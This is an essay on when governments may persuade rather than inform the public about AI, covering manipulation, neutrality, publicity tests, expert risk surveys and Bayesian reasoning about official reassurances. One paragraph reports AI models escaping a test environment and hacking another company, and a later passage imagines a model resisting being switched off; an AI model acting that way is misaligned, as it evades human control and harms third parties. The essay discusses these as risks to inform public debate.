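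One objection is that a state can spin as well as a company can, sometimes with fewer rules to stop it. *Health communication in and out of public health emergencies* (Oxman, Fretheim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two flu drugs, Relenza and Tamiflu. The US Food and Drug Administration made the manufacturers state on the label that the drugs had not been proven to reduce complications of flu. Another federal agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, could still claim that they did, and that they saved lives.

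A counter-campaign about AI could also mislead people unintentionally. Laroia and Slaiman want the public to know that chatbots are "predictive text machines". That phrase describes how language models produce words, but it is a poor guide to what AI systems can do. On 22 July 2026, 20 days after their essay appeared, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. People who had learned to think of AI as predictive text would have been less prepared for that news.

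The tobacco settlement suggests that a state can raise the money and set the limits for a campaign, then leave the writing to an independent body that the companies can sue. This worked for smoking partly because scientists agreed about the harm, so advertising only one side carried little risk. An equivalent body for AI would have to cover matters on which experts disagree.

### A state that knows of a danger must warn people

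1. The state knows of a serious danger that citizens could not easily discover for themselves.
2. People who hear about it in time can reduce the harm.
3. A government's first responsibility is to protect its citizens.

Therefore the state must warn people and help them prepare.

In November 2024 Sweden began sending a booklet, the Swedish Civil Contingencies Agency's *In case of crisis or war* (2024), to all of its roughly five million households. It explains what each siren means, how to stop heavy bleeding and how to find a shelter, and advises people to store at least three litres of water per person per day and enough cash for a week. The agency, now called the Swedish Civil Defence and Resilience Agency, explains why in *Download or order the brochure In case of crisis or war*. In a crisis the authorities will not have enough resources to help everyone at once, so people who can manage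 alone for a week leave more help for those who cannot.

This was the fifth version since 1943, and the brochure's tone has changed with the evidence. When the 2018 edition came out, the agency's head said there was "no cause for alarm" (The Barents Observer, *Sweden issues first brochure on war and crisis preparedness since Cold War*, 2018). The 2024 edition, which followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, tells readers to prepare for an armed attack.

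Most of the booklet is public information, but some of it is persuasion. The government commissioned it partly to make people more willing to defend the country. It says that Sweden "will never surrender" and that any suggestion to the contrary is false. This warning also guards against forged announcements of surrender, which an enemy might broadcast.

In *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), George Franco, a retired US Army Special Forces officer, pointed to Sweden and Taiwan and proposed that the United States use training, local stockpiles, pamphlets and media campaigns to prepare its citizens for attacks that involve AI. Other regions send help after a hurricane, but a cyberattack could hit many regions at once, so each might have to look after itself.

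Asking households to prepare makes more sense for cyberattacks than for the worst dangers. Stored water would do little for a household if people permanently lost control of AI, and a warning that nobody can act on may only frighten people, or may not even frighten them. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) points out that people tend to avoid reminders of death, misjudge exponential growth and struggle to engage with information unconnected to their own lives.

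Sweden's booklet partly answers this, since it covers nuclear weapons in a few lines. It advises readers to take cover as they would in an air raid and explains that radiation falls drastically after a couple of days. Officials could give similar advice about the more immediate effects of an AI disaster, because stored water and cash are useful in a blackout whether an AI-run attack or a storm caused it. Citizens can do more about loss of control over AI as voters than as householders. Voters also need to know about the danger, but a government that tells them which policy to support is engaging in politics rather than civil defence.

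### Is the fear unfounded or the danger real?

Whether a government has good reason to calm fears about AI or to warn people about it depends on whether the danger is real. The government therefore has to judge the risk of each harm separately before choosing, rather than rely on its general view of AI. A ministry could consistently reassure patients about a well-tested AI tool that reads medical scans while warning hospitals about AI-run cyberattacks.

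That judgement can go out of date quickly. In the 2025 survey, 59% of respondents saw AI as a risk to Britain's national security, which Gilbert and Zandermann found especially concerning. In July 2026, Ahmed's *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (2026) reported that politicians in London increasingly favoured such recognition. If ministers had spent that year trying to reduce public concern, they would have been arguing against a view that was becoming more common in Parliament.

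Experts still disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is. Ministers will see public fear as a problem to correct if they assume the danger is negligible, and public calm as a problem if they assume it is large. In either case, they are not justified in trying to change public attitudes until they have shown the public their evidence.

### When is information not enough?

Oxman and colleagues propose criteria for when officials may try to persuade people as well as inform them. Persuasion is easier to justify when the risk is greater and one person's behaviour affects others more, and harder to justify when it is less certain that the behaviour does more good than harm. Officials should also be confident that most well-informed people would accept their reasons. Some philosophers are stricter. Brown (2024) argues in *‘Sneaky’ Persuasion in Public Health Risk Communication* that official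 messages about health risks should inform people's decisions and not aim at a particular result.

Under Oxman and colleagues' test, the argument about lost benefits mostly justifies informing people rather than persuading them, because someone who declines to use a chatbot mainly affects themselves. Vaccination, to which Gilbert and Zandermann compare AI, differs because it often protects other people too. The exceptions are uses of AI in which one person's refusal harms others. The second wave of the UK government's *Public attitudes to data and AI* survey gives the example of data-sharing schemes. When wary people stay out of them, the data become less representative, and decisions based on the data may be unfair to the people who are missing.

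The duty to give accurate information justifies informing the public, and the argument about paid persuaders justifies spending enough to make that information as hard to miss as the advertisements. Neither shows which attitude the public should end up with, so officials who want to persuade need a further reason.

The duty to warn is the best reason for a government to use persuasion, provided that the danger is well established and people's precautions also protect others. Sweden can reasonably urge households to store a week's supplies, because those that don't will draw on help that others need. An AI catastrophe could be severe enough to justify persuasion, but the danger is not well enough established. A government could still tell its citizens that the heads of several leading AI companies fear a catastrophe, explain why other experts disagree, and encourage everyone to keep some water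 and cash at home.

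## Why might it be wrong, even when the message is true?

A government can have a good reason to persuade people, get every fact right and still wrong them. It may be shaping the public opinion it is supposed to follow, steering people instead of reasoning with them, or taking sides where it should stay neutral. How serious each objection is depends on the message, so it helps to apply them to three example messages.

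- "Vaccines prevent measles." Two doses protect about 97 people in 100, and few medical facts are better established.
- "AI will create more jobs than it destroys." Economists disagree about this, and nobody can check a forecast until its date has passed.
- "AI takeover is a hoax." Experts disagree about how likely a takeover is, but "hoax" also implies that the people who warn of one are lying. That would be false even if AI never threatened anyone, as long as they believed what they were saying.

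### Circular consent

A democratic government gets its authority from the public's agreement, so it is supposed to find out whether the public agrees, not produce that agreement. In *When Government Speaks*, the American law professor Mark Yudof (1983) wrote that when officials work to produce citizens who support them, "[c]onsent and majority rule become circular." The government is then asking permission from people whose answer it has helped to shape.

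A government can bias people's perception of risk without lying. Yudof pointed out that it may have enough money to drown out private voices, that its prestige gives its statements an advantage, and that it may withhold information nobody else has.

Two of his examples show when the objection applies. The US Department of Agriculture hired Spider-Man for 30-second commercials about the nutritional benefits of fresh fruit, which were meant to change what people ate. Alaska's legislature voted to spend $2.3 million on advertising to win support for a pending federal bill that would open up the state's natural resources. The objection applies to the Alaskan advertising because any official who later cited public support for the bill would have been citing something the state had partly paid for.

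The measles message is mostly like the fruit commercials, because parents act on it themselves. But if a health ministry used it to build support for compulsory vaccination and then cited polls showing that support as a reason to go ahead, the justification would be circular.

The jobs message is more like the Alaskan campaign. Voters have to decide whether to tax AI companies, slow the spread of AI at work or pay for retraining, and their expectations about jobs affect all three decisions. If a ministry spends a year promising new jobs and then cites a poll showing that most people support its AI strategy, that poll is weak evidence that they consent to it.

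The hoax message also attacks the people who might correct it. The legal scholar Jack Balkin argued on the law blog Balkinization (2020) that a public that does not trust the press will not benefit from the press's checks on government falsehoods. Much the same applies to AI researchers when a president calls them conspirators. Trump began his posts seven weeks before midterm elections in which voters would judge his party's record, including on AI.

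Yudof thought that even democratic governments must lead, inform and teach. He saw consent as a continuing process in which officials and citizens influence each other, and thought it a mistake to look for the actual agreement of every citizen, or even of a majority on each issue. In his view, consent requires that citizens have a real opportunity to make up their own minds and talk back. By that standard, a ministry may argue that AI will create jobs if trade unions and sceptical economists can reach the public about as easily as it can.

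The philosopher Bernard Williams set a stricter standard, under which people's acceptance of a government's justification does not count if the government's own coercive power produced it. Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, objects that this rules out too much. Some people accept a state because its power over others is part of their own identity, though nobody has coerced them. An American might support the administration's AI policy out of pride in being ahead of China, for example. This may be a poor reason, but the state is not dominating that person. Aytac would keep the principle for cases of domination, including subtle ones such as indoctrination through compulsory schooling. The principle is therefore more relevant to Beijing's AI classes, which children cannot skip, than to posters, which anyone can ignore.

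### Steering people for their own good

Few philosophers accept that it doesn't matter much how a health ministry gets parents to the clinic, as long as fewer children catch measles. Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Tonya, who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. Irving manipulates her into sticking to her decision. He probably does the right thing overall, but it would still have been better to help her without manipulating her. If so, manipulation can be wrong in itself even when its target benefits.

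One explanation is that manipulators do not care whether the reasons they offer are good. Claudia Mills, quoted in the entry, says they treat reasons as "causal levers", so a bad reason that works is as useful to them as a good one. Massimo Renzo adds that they use a person's ability to make decisions for ends the person did not choose. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, objects to manipulation on grounds of both autonomy and dignity. He also warns that manipulated choices may serve the manipulator's welfare rather than the chooser's.

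Manipulation does not require a lie. *Mad Men and Manipulation*, an excerpt from Sunstein's *The Ethics of Influence* (2016), gives the example of a fictional Kodak commercial in the television series *Mad Men* that sells a slide projector by making people nostalgic.

A ministry could write ten true slogans, test them on the public and use whichever persuades the most people. Noggle reports that the political theorist William Gorton worries about similar experiments on American voters, in which the researchers valued a message only for its power to get people to the polls. A true slogan can work because people misunderstand it. For instance, some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if a surgeon says that 90% survive it than if the surgeon says that 10% die. A ministry that tests "protects 97 in 100" against "fails in 3 in 100" may well find the same effect.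 The ministry could avoid exploiting this effect by printing both figures.

The philosopher Sarah Buss doubts that the wrong of manipulation has much to do with autonomy. She argues that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that reasonable people would not want to be free of all manipulation, because romance often depends on it. But romance is a poor guide to how a ministry may treat citizens. Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it breaks the terms of a particular relationship. On that view, the artifice that people may expect when flirting could be wrong in a health leaflet, because readers expect the ministry to inform them straightforwardly.

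The objection can also be overstated for small things. Robert Goodin, who catalogued the methods of political manipulation in 1980, found only a few of his cases "ethically worrisome", according to City Ethics' *Summer Reading*. A catchy vaccination jingle is unlikely to be one of them. The larger worry is that a government will get used to manipulative methods and stop trying to explain things. The New Republic quotes the philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who would rather "be made a better chooser" than have someone take advantage of his thoughtlessness, even for his own benefit.

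The measles message helps people choose better, because parents who want healthy children can better act on that wish once they learn that the vaccine works. The jobs message may not help even if it is true. Suppose AI creates more jobs than it destroys, but most translators lose their work. A translator who hears the slogan may feel reassured and put off retraining, although a national total is a poor guide to the prospects for translators. The hoax message gives people a reason to despise those who doubt that AI systems will stay under human control, without giving any reason to think the doubters are wrong.

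Even so, most philosophers allow that manipulation is sometimes justified. In another of Noggle's examples, an interrogator manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. A health ministry facing a measles outbreak is in a slightly similar position. It knows that the disease is spreading and how to stop it, and this might excuse an advertisement that frightens parents a little more than it should. Officials who fear an AI takeover, or losing the AI race to China, may feel that they are in this position too. But the interrogator knows that there is a bomb. The less certain officials are of the danger, the weaker this excuse becomes, whether they want to frighten people or calm them down.

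### Taking sides

Citizens who disagree with a campaign still have to pay for it. Some people therefore think that a state that acts for everyone should stay neutral on contested questions. In a 1943 case about schools that forced children to salute the flag, US Supreme Court Justice Robert Jackson wrote that no official can prescribe "what shall be orthodox in politics".

Jamal Greene, an American constitutional lawyer, replies in *Government Counterspeech* (2022) that Jackson objected to compelling children to salute, not to the salute itself. Greene thinks a government cannot speak neutrally, because choosing what to say means preferring some views to others. Schools choose what to teach, and health agencies choose what to recommend. If every taxpayer could refuse to pay for messages they disliked, governing together would become impossible.

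Greene does think official speech has limits, however. He imagines a government that wants people to wear face masks in a pandemic and has reliable evidence that masks work. It could publish the evidence, pay influencers to share it or reply to people who are spreading falsehoods. It could also hire a company whose bots insult those people's intelligence and question their loyalty. The message about masks would be the same in each case. Greene thinks official speech need not be neutral, but ideally it "should not be personal". Of the three messages, only the hoax message is personal, since it singles out the people who give the warnings.

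The political theorist Corey Brettschneider, in *When the State Speaks, What Should It Say?*, goes further and argues that a democratic state must take sides on some matters. His main example is the Ku Klux Klan. He argues that the state should protect the Klan's speech, because free citizens have to be able to hear and reject even hateful ideas, but should also publicly criticise it. The right to free speech rests on the idea that all citizens are free and equal, which the Klan denies. If the state protects the Klan's speech without comment, people may think that it approves of the content or does not care.

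He limits this duty in two ways. The state may not use threats or punishment to change people's minds, and it should condemn only views that are hostile to equal citizenship or that no one could plausibly reconcile with it. People who oppose affirmative action, for example, may have a reasonable idea of equality, so the state should not condemn them.

The belief that AI will destroy jobs and the fear of an AI takeover are both compatible with equal citizenship, so Brettschneider's argument gives a state no duty to oppose them. The duty doesn't cover the measles message either, but he says that public health announcements, such as warnings about smoking, may be permissible for other reasons. He also allows politicians to give opinions on controversial matters when they speak for themselves. A minister can therefore promise new jobs in an election speech, because voters will understand the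 promise as one party's opinion. Putting the same promise on employment ministry posters is harder to defend.

A state also finds it hard to stay neutral by saying nothing. Brettschneider draws on work by Elizabeth Anderson and Richard Pildes, who argue that a state conveys messages through whatever it does. A benefits office that uses a chatbot to deal with claims implies that this is an acceptable way to treat claimants, even if no official ever says so. This is a good reply to demands for perfect neutrality, but it does not justify a campaign, because the office has to choose some way of dealing with claims but does not have to buy advertisements about how much people will like it.

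Fox (2016) criticises Brettschneider for paying too little attention to the dangers of non-rational persuasion by the state. Even a state with the right values could spread them wrongly, because a ban on threats and punishment would still let it use frightening music and flattering images.

### Disputed facts and disputed values

People can disagree about a message because the evidence is unsettled or because they value different things. "Every child must be vaccinated against measles to attend school" rests on settled evidence, but people disagree about whether the state should compel parents. Hardly anyone wants people to lose control of AI, but experts disagree about how likely that is. The jobs message involves both kinds of disagreement. Economists disagree about the total number of jobs, and citizens disagree about whether a higher total makes up for what happens to people who lose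 their jobs.

What officials can fairly say depends on whether the dispute is over values, evidence or both. If only the values are in dispute, officials can state the facts firmly and leave politicians to argue openly for the rule. If only the evidence is in dispute, they can name the outcome everyone wants to avoid and report what each group of experts believes. When both are in dispute, a campaign has little to promote. The government can still tell people what it will do for them if they lose their jobs, which most would probably find more useful than a forecast.

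Schipani argues in *Journalism and Public Trust in Science* that most science relevant to policy has not reached a robust consensus, and gives the example of early disagreements about whether widespread mask-wearing would slow the spread of COVID-19. Officials cannot wait for every question to become as settled as the science on the measles vaccine, but they can avoid presenting open questions as settled.

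### Can openness mislead people?

The philosopher Stephen John argues in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* that telling people everything and letting them judge can go wrong, even though it might seem to answer all of these objections. He denies that scientists have any basic duty to be sincere, honest, open or transparent.

Moore (2018), in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust*, explains John's reasoning. People who trust a scientific claim assume that claims meeting scientific standards deserve belief, and that the institutions behind the claim apply those standards properly. Climate sceptics usually accept the first assumption and doubt the second. But many people judge scientific institutions by a false picture of how scientists work, so seeing how science is actually done can make sound science look dishonest.

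In 2009, emails between climate scientists became public. One scientist had written of using a colleague's "trick" on some temperature data. The emails looked bad, but Moore says that on closer inspection they contained nothing like corruption or fraud. John concludes that experts may sometimes "well-lead" the public, which means hiding complications to bring people to the best-supported belief.

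*Lying increases trust in science* argues that openness about good news raises trust in science, but openness about bad news lowers it. The paper recommends teaching people that science is fallible, so that bad news does not shock them, and despite its title it does not recommend lying.

John's argument works best for the measles message. A few vaccinated children still catch measles, and parents who think a working vaccine never fails may take one such case as proof that the vaccine is useless. A short poster that leaves out these rare cases will lead most readers to a true belief.

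Economists disagree about how AI will affect jobs, so there is no agreed belief to lead people to. Moore quotes the economist Dani Rodrik, who says that economists freely discuss the mixed effects of trade agreements in seminars but avoid admitting them in public, so as not to give "ammunition to the barbarians". Economists who favour AI may be tempted to do the same. They would then be hiding the disagreement among economists, which is what the public most needs to know about the forecasts. John's rule that scientists should not engage in "wishful speaking" would help here. On a natural reading, it forbids asserting something because it would be convenient for people to believe it, and the jobs message would be very convenient for a ministry with an AI adoption target.

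The hoax message creates the kind of misunderstanding that worries John. Readers of the climate emails took normal scientific behaviour as a sign of fraud. Trump made a similar mistake when he treated AI executives' requests for regulation as suspicious.

Moore's main reply to John is that well-leading cannot work if the audience knows about it. It also depends on people already trusting the experts, so it is least useful where trust is lowest. He compares it to medicine in 1961, when a survey suggested that 90% of doctors would choose not to tell patients they had cancer. Kelsall's *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities* also rejects John's position.

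Moore's alternative relies on people whom the public already trusts to investigate on its behalf. Citizens do not have to read the scientists' emails themselves if a parliamentary committee, a newspaper or a campaign group can do it competently. During the AIDS crisis, the activist group ACT UP learned enough about clinical trials to challenge how researchers ran them, and many people in the affected communities relied on its judgement. A trade union could similarly ask its own economist to examine a ministry's jobs forecast.

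Outside scrutiny matters more when nobody can check the result in time. Moore discusses the economist Andrea Prat's argument that it is better to judge fund managers by their yearly returns than to make them explain their strategy, because managers who have to explain themselves may choose whatever sounds sensible to the client. Judging by results could work for the measles vaccine, since anyone can compare the number of cases before and after. It would work slowly for jobs, and it does not work for AI takeover, because by the time the result was clear it would be too late. The public can then only examine the reasons, so a government that wants people to believe there is no danger has to let critics see why it thinks so.

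### The publicity test

In *Nudge*, their book about steering people towards better choices, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein endorse the philosopher John Rawls's publicity principle as a check on official influence. The principle rules out any policy that a government could not, or would not, justify openly to the public. One of their reasons is that a government that breaks it faces embarrassment or worse if the truth comes out, but the more important reason is respect for the people it governs.

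Dowding et al. propose a related "hypothetical disclosure test" to measure how manipulative an influence is. For a campaign, one could apply it by considering whether the posters would still persuade anyone if the government printed its aims and methods at the bottom of each one.

For the measles message, the small print might read: "We want 95% of children to have two doses, because measles spreads easily and babies are too young for the vaccine. We tested several posters and chose the one that led the most parents to book. About 3 in 100 vaccinated people are not protected, and the full figures are on our website." Most parents would not mind. This also keeps the reasonable part of John's argument, because a ministry can simplify its message while openly saying so and telling people where to find the rest.

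The small print for the jobs message might read: "We want you to worry less about AI, because worry slows adoption. Economists disagree about the number of jobs, and we picked the forecast we liked best. The new jobs may not go to the people who lose the old ones." Hardly anyone would find the poster reassuring after reading this. The ministry could fix the poster by printing the range of forecasts and its plans for people who lose their work, but then it would be giving public information rather than persuading.

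For the hoax message, it might read: "We don't want you to demand slower AI development, because we could lose our lead over China and the stock market might fall. We have not shown that the warnings are wrong, so we are asking you to distrust the people who make them." The first sentence would do the message little damage, since Trump says openly that he wants to stay ahead of China. The second would ruin it for anyone trying to work out whether AI is dangerous.

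Disclosing the aim might not ruin the message for everyone. Some of Trump's supporters dislike the people warning about AI and would enjoy the attack on them even if he admitted its purpose. A campaign can pass the publicity test with a friendly audience and still be manipulative, as the Daisy advertisement was despite its obvious aim. The relevant audience for the test is therefore the people whose minds the government wants to change. For the hoax message, that means someone who is worried about AI and has not yet decided whom to believe.

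## When does a campaign bias the public's view of risk?

Comparing the public's view of a risk with experts' views is a good way to check for bias when experts agree, as researchers do about how well the measles vaccine protects people. Experts disagree so widely about catastrophic AI risk that almost any public opinion matches some of them, so the comparison works badly there. A ministry can make the public look mistaken simply by choosing which experts to quote.

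### Current estimates of AI risk

In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) lists three high estimates of the risk of human extinction that AI researchers gave in September 2026. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the risk above 10% within ten years. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown.

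People who worry about AI are more likely to work on its safety and to speak about it, so the risk estimates that people volunteer will tend to be high. Worried people are also more likely to attend events about AI risk. Before one such event at Harvard, the audience's average estimate was 50.5%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

Surveying a wider range of experts reduces this problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts by AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing how others answered. Among polls of the American public, Quinnipiac University Poll's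 *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out two weeks after Trump's first "hoax" posts, and The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) came out before them.

| Survey | People asked | Question, in brief | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | AI experts | Chance by 2100 that AI causes a catastrophe killing over 10% of people | Median 2% if AI progresses slowly to 2030, 10% if it progresses rapidly |
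| Same survey | AI experts, superforecasters, public | Chance by 2050 of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | Medians of 62%, 70% and 35% |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, late 2025 | 272 AI experts from many countries | Chance that each of 24 AI risks turns catastrophic in 2025–2030 | Over 10% for 18 of the 24 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | US adults | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
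| The Argument, May–June 2026 | 3,008 US registered voters | Whether AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% said it is likely |

The Delphi study and the Forecasting Research Institute's survey used different definitions of catastrophe, so their figures are not directly comparable, although the Delphi figures look far more alarming. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses in the Delphi study, but it meant the deaths of more than 800 million people in the survey.

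The polls are hard to compare with either, because concern is not a probability. Someone who accepts the 2% figure accepts at least 16 million expected deaths, by the measure technical analysts use, and could reasonably be very concerned while agreeing with the median expert. But the 27% who called extinction likely expect something much worse than the median expert does. Yet only 6% of the same voters ranked AI among their top two issues.

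When the Forecasting Research Institute asked the public and experts the same question about a major harmful event, the public was less alarmed. But the public was more pessimistic about AI's overall effects. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) found that 42% of the public expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years, against 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. The public also expected slower progress. Its median forecast was that by 2037 AI would reliably complete software tasks that take an expert eight hours, whereas the experts expected this by 2030. A ministry that tried to align public opinion with expert opinion would therefore have to make people more hopeful about AI in general and more worried about a major harmful event.

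The public also doesn't share a single view of AI's risks that a campaign could correct. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) sorted 5,255 US adults into four groups by their answers to nine questions about AI's risks. It put 29% in a group called "Extreme Alarm" and 17.5% among the moderate sceptics. Views now also differ by politics. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 61% of American liberals and 44% of conservatives worry about this, though the two groups were almost level in 2023. Working in technology does not seem to remove the fear. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* found that 43% of people who had worked in the industry were concerned that some technology would end the human race, compared with 41% of all Americans.

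### Why expert estimates make a poor yardstick

Experts' estimates of AI risk depend on the wording of the question. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the wording. When the question asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", the median answer was 5% but the mean was 16.2%, because some researchers gave very high figures. A campaign could present either number as the average expert's view.

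*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 language models from 33 developers, all asked the same question about this risk, gave a median answer of 10%. The models learn largely from human writing, so this is hardly an independent opinion, but it gives a rough idea of what citizens may hear if they ask a chatbot.

Experts also have no track record on the most important question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes this point about forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. It cites a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30%. When experts disagree this much, a ministry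 that treats either forecast as neutral is taking a side.

Even people who discuss AI risk carefully can start from very different estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes an earlier project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither estimate can serve as the standard for calling the other group's supporters biased.

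### Judging how officials chose the message

There is no agreed estimate of AI's risks to check a message against, so it makes more sense to look at how officials arrived at the message, and three questions help with this.

1. Did they fix the direction before they reviewed the evidence?
2. Did they leave out facts that count against the message?
3. Would the message change if the evidence did?

Before any persuasion campaign begins, officials decide which way it will push public opinion, so what matters is whether they had the evidence before they decided. A health ministry that reads the vaccine trials, concludes that the vaccine works and then hires an advertising agency has done things in the right order. If a technology ministry signs its advertising contract in March and receives its risk assessment in June, the assessment cannot have shaped the message. Auditors can often tell which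 came first by checking the dates.

Omissions are harder to judge because every message leaves something out. An omission matters if the missing fact would change a reasonable reader's conclusion, as with the extra biopsies that the health ministry kept out of its X-ray leaflet. Comparing the public message with the officials' own briefing will reveal many of these omissions.

An agency's past behaviour helps show whether it would change its message if the evidence changed. Sweden's crisis booklet, for example, became more urgent after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. An agency without such a history could announce which findings would make it withdraw a campaign. A ministry running posters saying AI is safe might promise to take them down if government testers found a model that could resist being switched off. If the ministry can't think of any finding that would make it take the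 posters down, people should not treat them as evidence about AI.

Trump's "hoax" posts do badly by this standard, because competition with China and the money at stake would be reasons to calm the public regardless of what researchers learned about loss of control. His later, more cautious remarks suggest that his position has shifted somewhat, but they are much weaker evidence of an open mind than a published review would be.

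A campaign can fail this test and still be right. A minister may be willing to praise the measles vaccine without reading a single trial, but the vaccine still works. A ministry can also cheat on the test by commissioning a review whose conclusion it has already chosen. The test shows how much weight a message deserves, and that weight can be quantified.

### How much is a reassurance worth?

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, describes how far a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. People should start from how likely the danger seemed before they heard the message, then compare how likely the agency would be to send that message if the danger were real with how likely it would be if there were no danger. If the two are about equally likely, the message should change their estimate very little.

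Imagine 1,000 AI systems, of which 100 are dangerous. Someone who knows nothing else about a system should give it a 10% chance of being dangerous. Agency A likes to calm people down. It reassures the public about 95% of the safe systems and 90% of the dangerous ones, so it gives 855 reassurances about safe systems and 90 about dangerous ones. That makes 945 reassurances, and 90 out of 945 is about 9.5%. Written as a formula:

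chance of danger after A's reassurance = (0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.09 ÷ 0.945 ≈ 9.5%

Hearing A should therefore lower the estimate by only half a point.

Agency B tests carefully before it speaks. It reassures people about 90% of the safe systems and 20% of the dangerous ones, which makes 810 reassurances about safe systems and 20 about dangerous ones:

chance of danger after B's reassurance = (0.10 × 0.20) ÷ (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.90) = 0.02 ÷ 0.83 ≈ 2.4%

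The two agencies might publish identical statements. People who mistake A's statement for B's will estimate the risk at 2.4% when they should estimate it at 9.5%. People who know what A is like will hardly be misled, which is one reason hiding the source does so much damage. People who have grown used to A may also ignore B's reassurance and stay more afraid than they should be.

A's bias would be hard to detect from its overall record. About 90% of its reassurances turn out to be right, but 90% of the systems were safe to begin with. When warnings are counted too, A gives the right message about 865 of the 1,000 systems and B about 890. They differ much more on the 100 dangerous systems, where A warns people about 10 and B about 80. The best evidence about an agency is therefore what it said about things that later went wrong. No AI catastrophe has occurred, so people have to rely on the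 agency's record with smaller harms, which may be a poor guide.

Repetition can make the error worse. If B carried out a second, independent review and reassured people again, their estimate should fall to about 0.5%, but a second poster about the same review should not change it. Someone who sees the slogan at a bus stop, on television and in a child's school bag may still feel that they have heard it from three sources.

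The same reasoning applies to an agency that always warns. It would warn about all 1,000 systems, 100 of which are dangerous, so its warning should leave the estimate at 10%. B warns about 80 dangerous systems and 90 safe ones, so a warning from B should raise the estimate to 80 out of 170, or about 47%. People who mistake the agency that always warns for B overestimate the risk by about 37 percentage points.

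That is a much bigger error than the seven points caused by mistaking A for B, partly because an estimate of 10% has far more room to rise than to fall. But false alarm isn't necessarily the worse problem. If a voter would support expensive safety tests at an estimate of 9.5% but not at 2.4%, A leads them to oppose tests that the evidence would have persuaded them to support. If the danger is a catastrophe, that could matter more than a lot of unnecessary worry.

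Nobody knows these percentages for a real ministry, but the three questions about process help estimate them. An agency that decided on its message before seeing any evidence will reassure people at about the same rate whether or not a system is dangerous, as A does.

### How true sentences can add up to a misleading message

Suppose a ministry finds that people are afraid of losing control of AI and publishes a leaflet called "Is AI safe?" In it, the ministry explains that AI helps doctors find tumours, that a person checks every benefits decision, and that the tax office's chatbot answered a million questions last year without a serious complaint. These claims could all be true, but they don't address the fear of losing control.

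These facts should reassure people very little. A tax chatbot would probably work well today even if far more capable systems were going to escape control in ten years. Suppose the chance that it works well is 99% if no catastrophe is coming and 98% if one is. By Bayes' rule, learning that it works well should then lower a 10% estimate of the risk of catastrophe to about 9.9%. Readers are unlikely to reason this way. The leaflet's title promises an answer about safety, so they will probably assume that it covers the most important dangers.

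Officials can write a leaflet like this without meaning to mislead, because it reflects the research they have. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) surveyed 30,698 people between November 2025 and March 2026. DSIT (2026) reported that 74% were concerned that AI might give inaccurate information, and that the benefit people named most often was easier access to information or advice. None of its headline findings on AI is about catastrophe. Academic research has the same gap. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and found that AGI was almost absent from them. It also found that attitudes vary greatly with how AI is used, so people's comfort with AI in a hospital is weak evidence of how they feel about systems beyond human control.

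Officials who want to steer public opinion can campaign on a subject that the public already likes. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026) covers Americans' expectations of AI in 13 areas. Medical research was the only one in which more people expected AI to do good than harm, by 57% to 16%. For personal privacy and data security, 69% expected harm and 6% expected good. A campaign about AI and cancer research could be accurate and popular while leaving out both privacy and catastrophic risks.

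Accurate statistics can mislead in the same way. Anyone could take two opposite slogans from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. "Experts put the risk of AI catastrophe below 1 in 1,000" is accurate, since the median expert gave a 0.08% chance by 2030 if AI progresses slowly, but it leaves out the deadline and the assumption of slow progress. "Experts think a major AI disaster is more likely than not" is also accurate, since the median was 62% by 2050, but it doesn't mention that 50 deaths would be enough to count.

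Warning campaigns can also mislead by omission. One could quote Williams's 70% figure without the condition that nobody regulates AI or slows it down. It could also report that experts saw a more than 10% chance of catastrophe from each of 18 risks, out of 24, but leave out that the number of such risks fell to five when the same experts assumed that governments and companies took pragmatic precautions.

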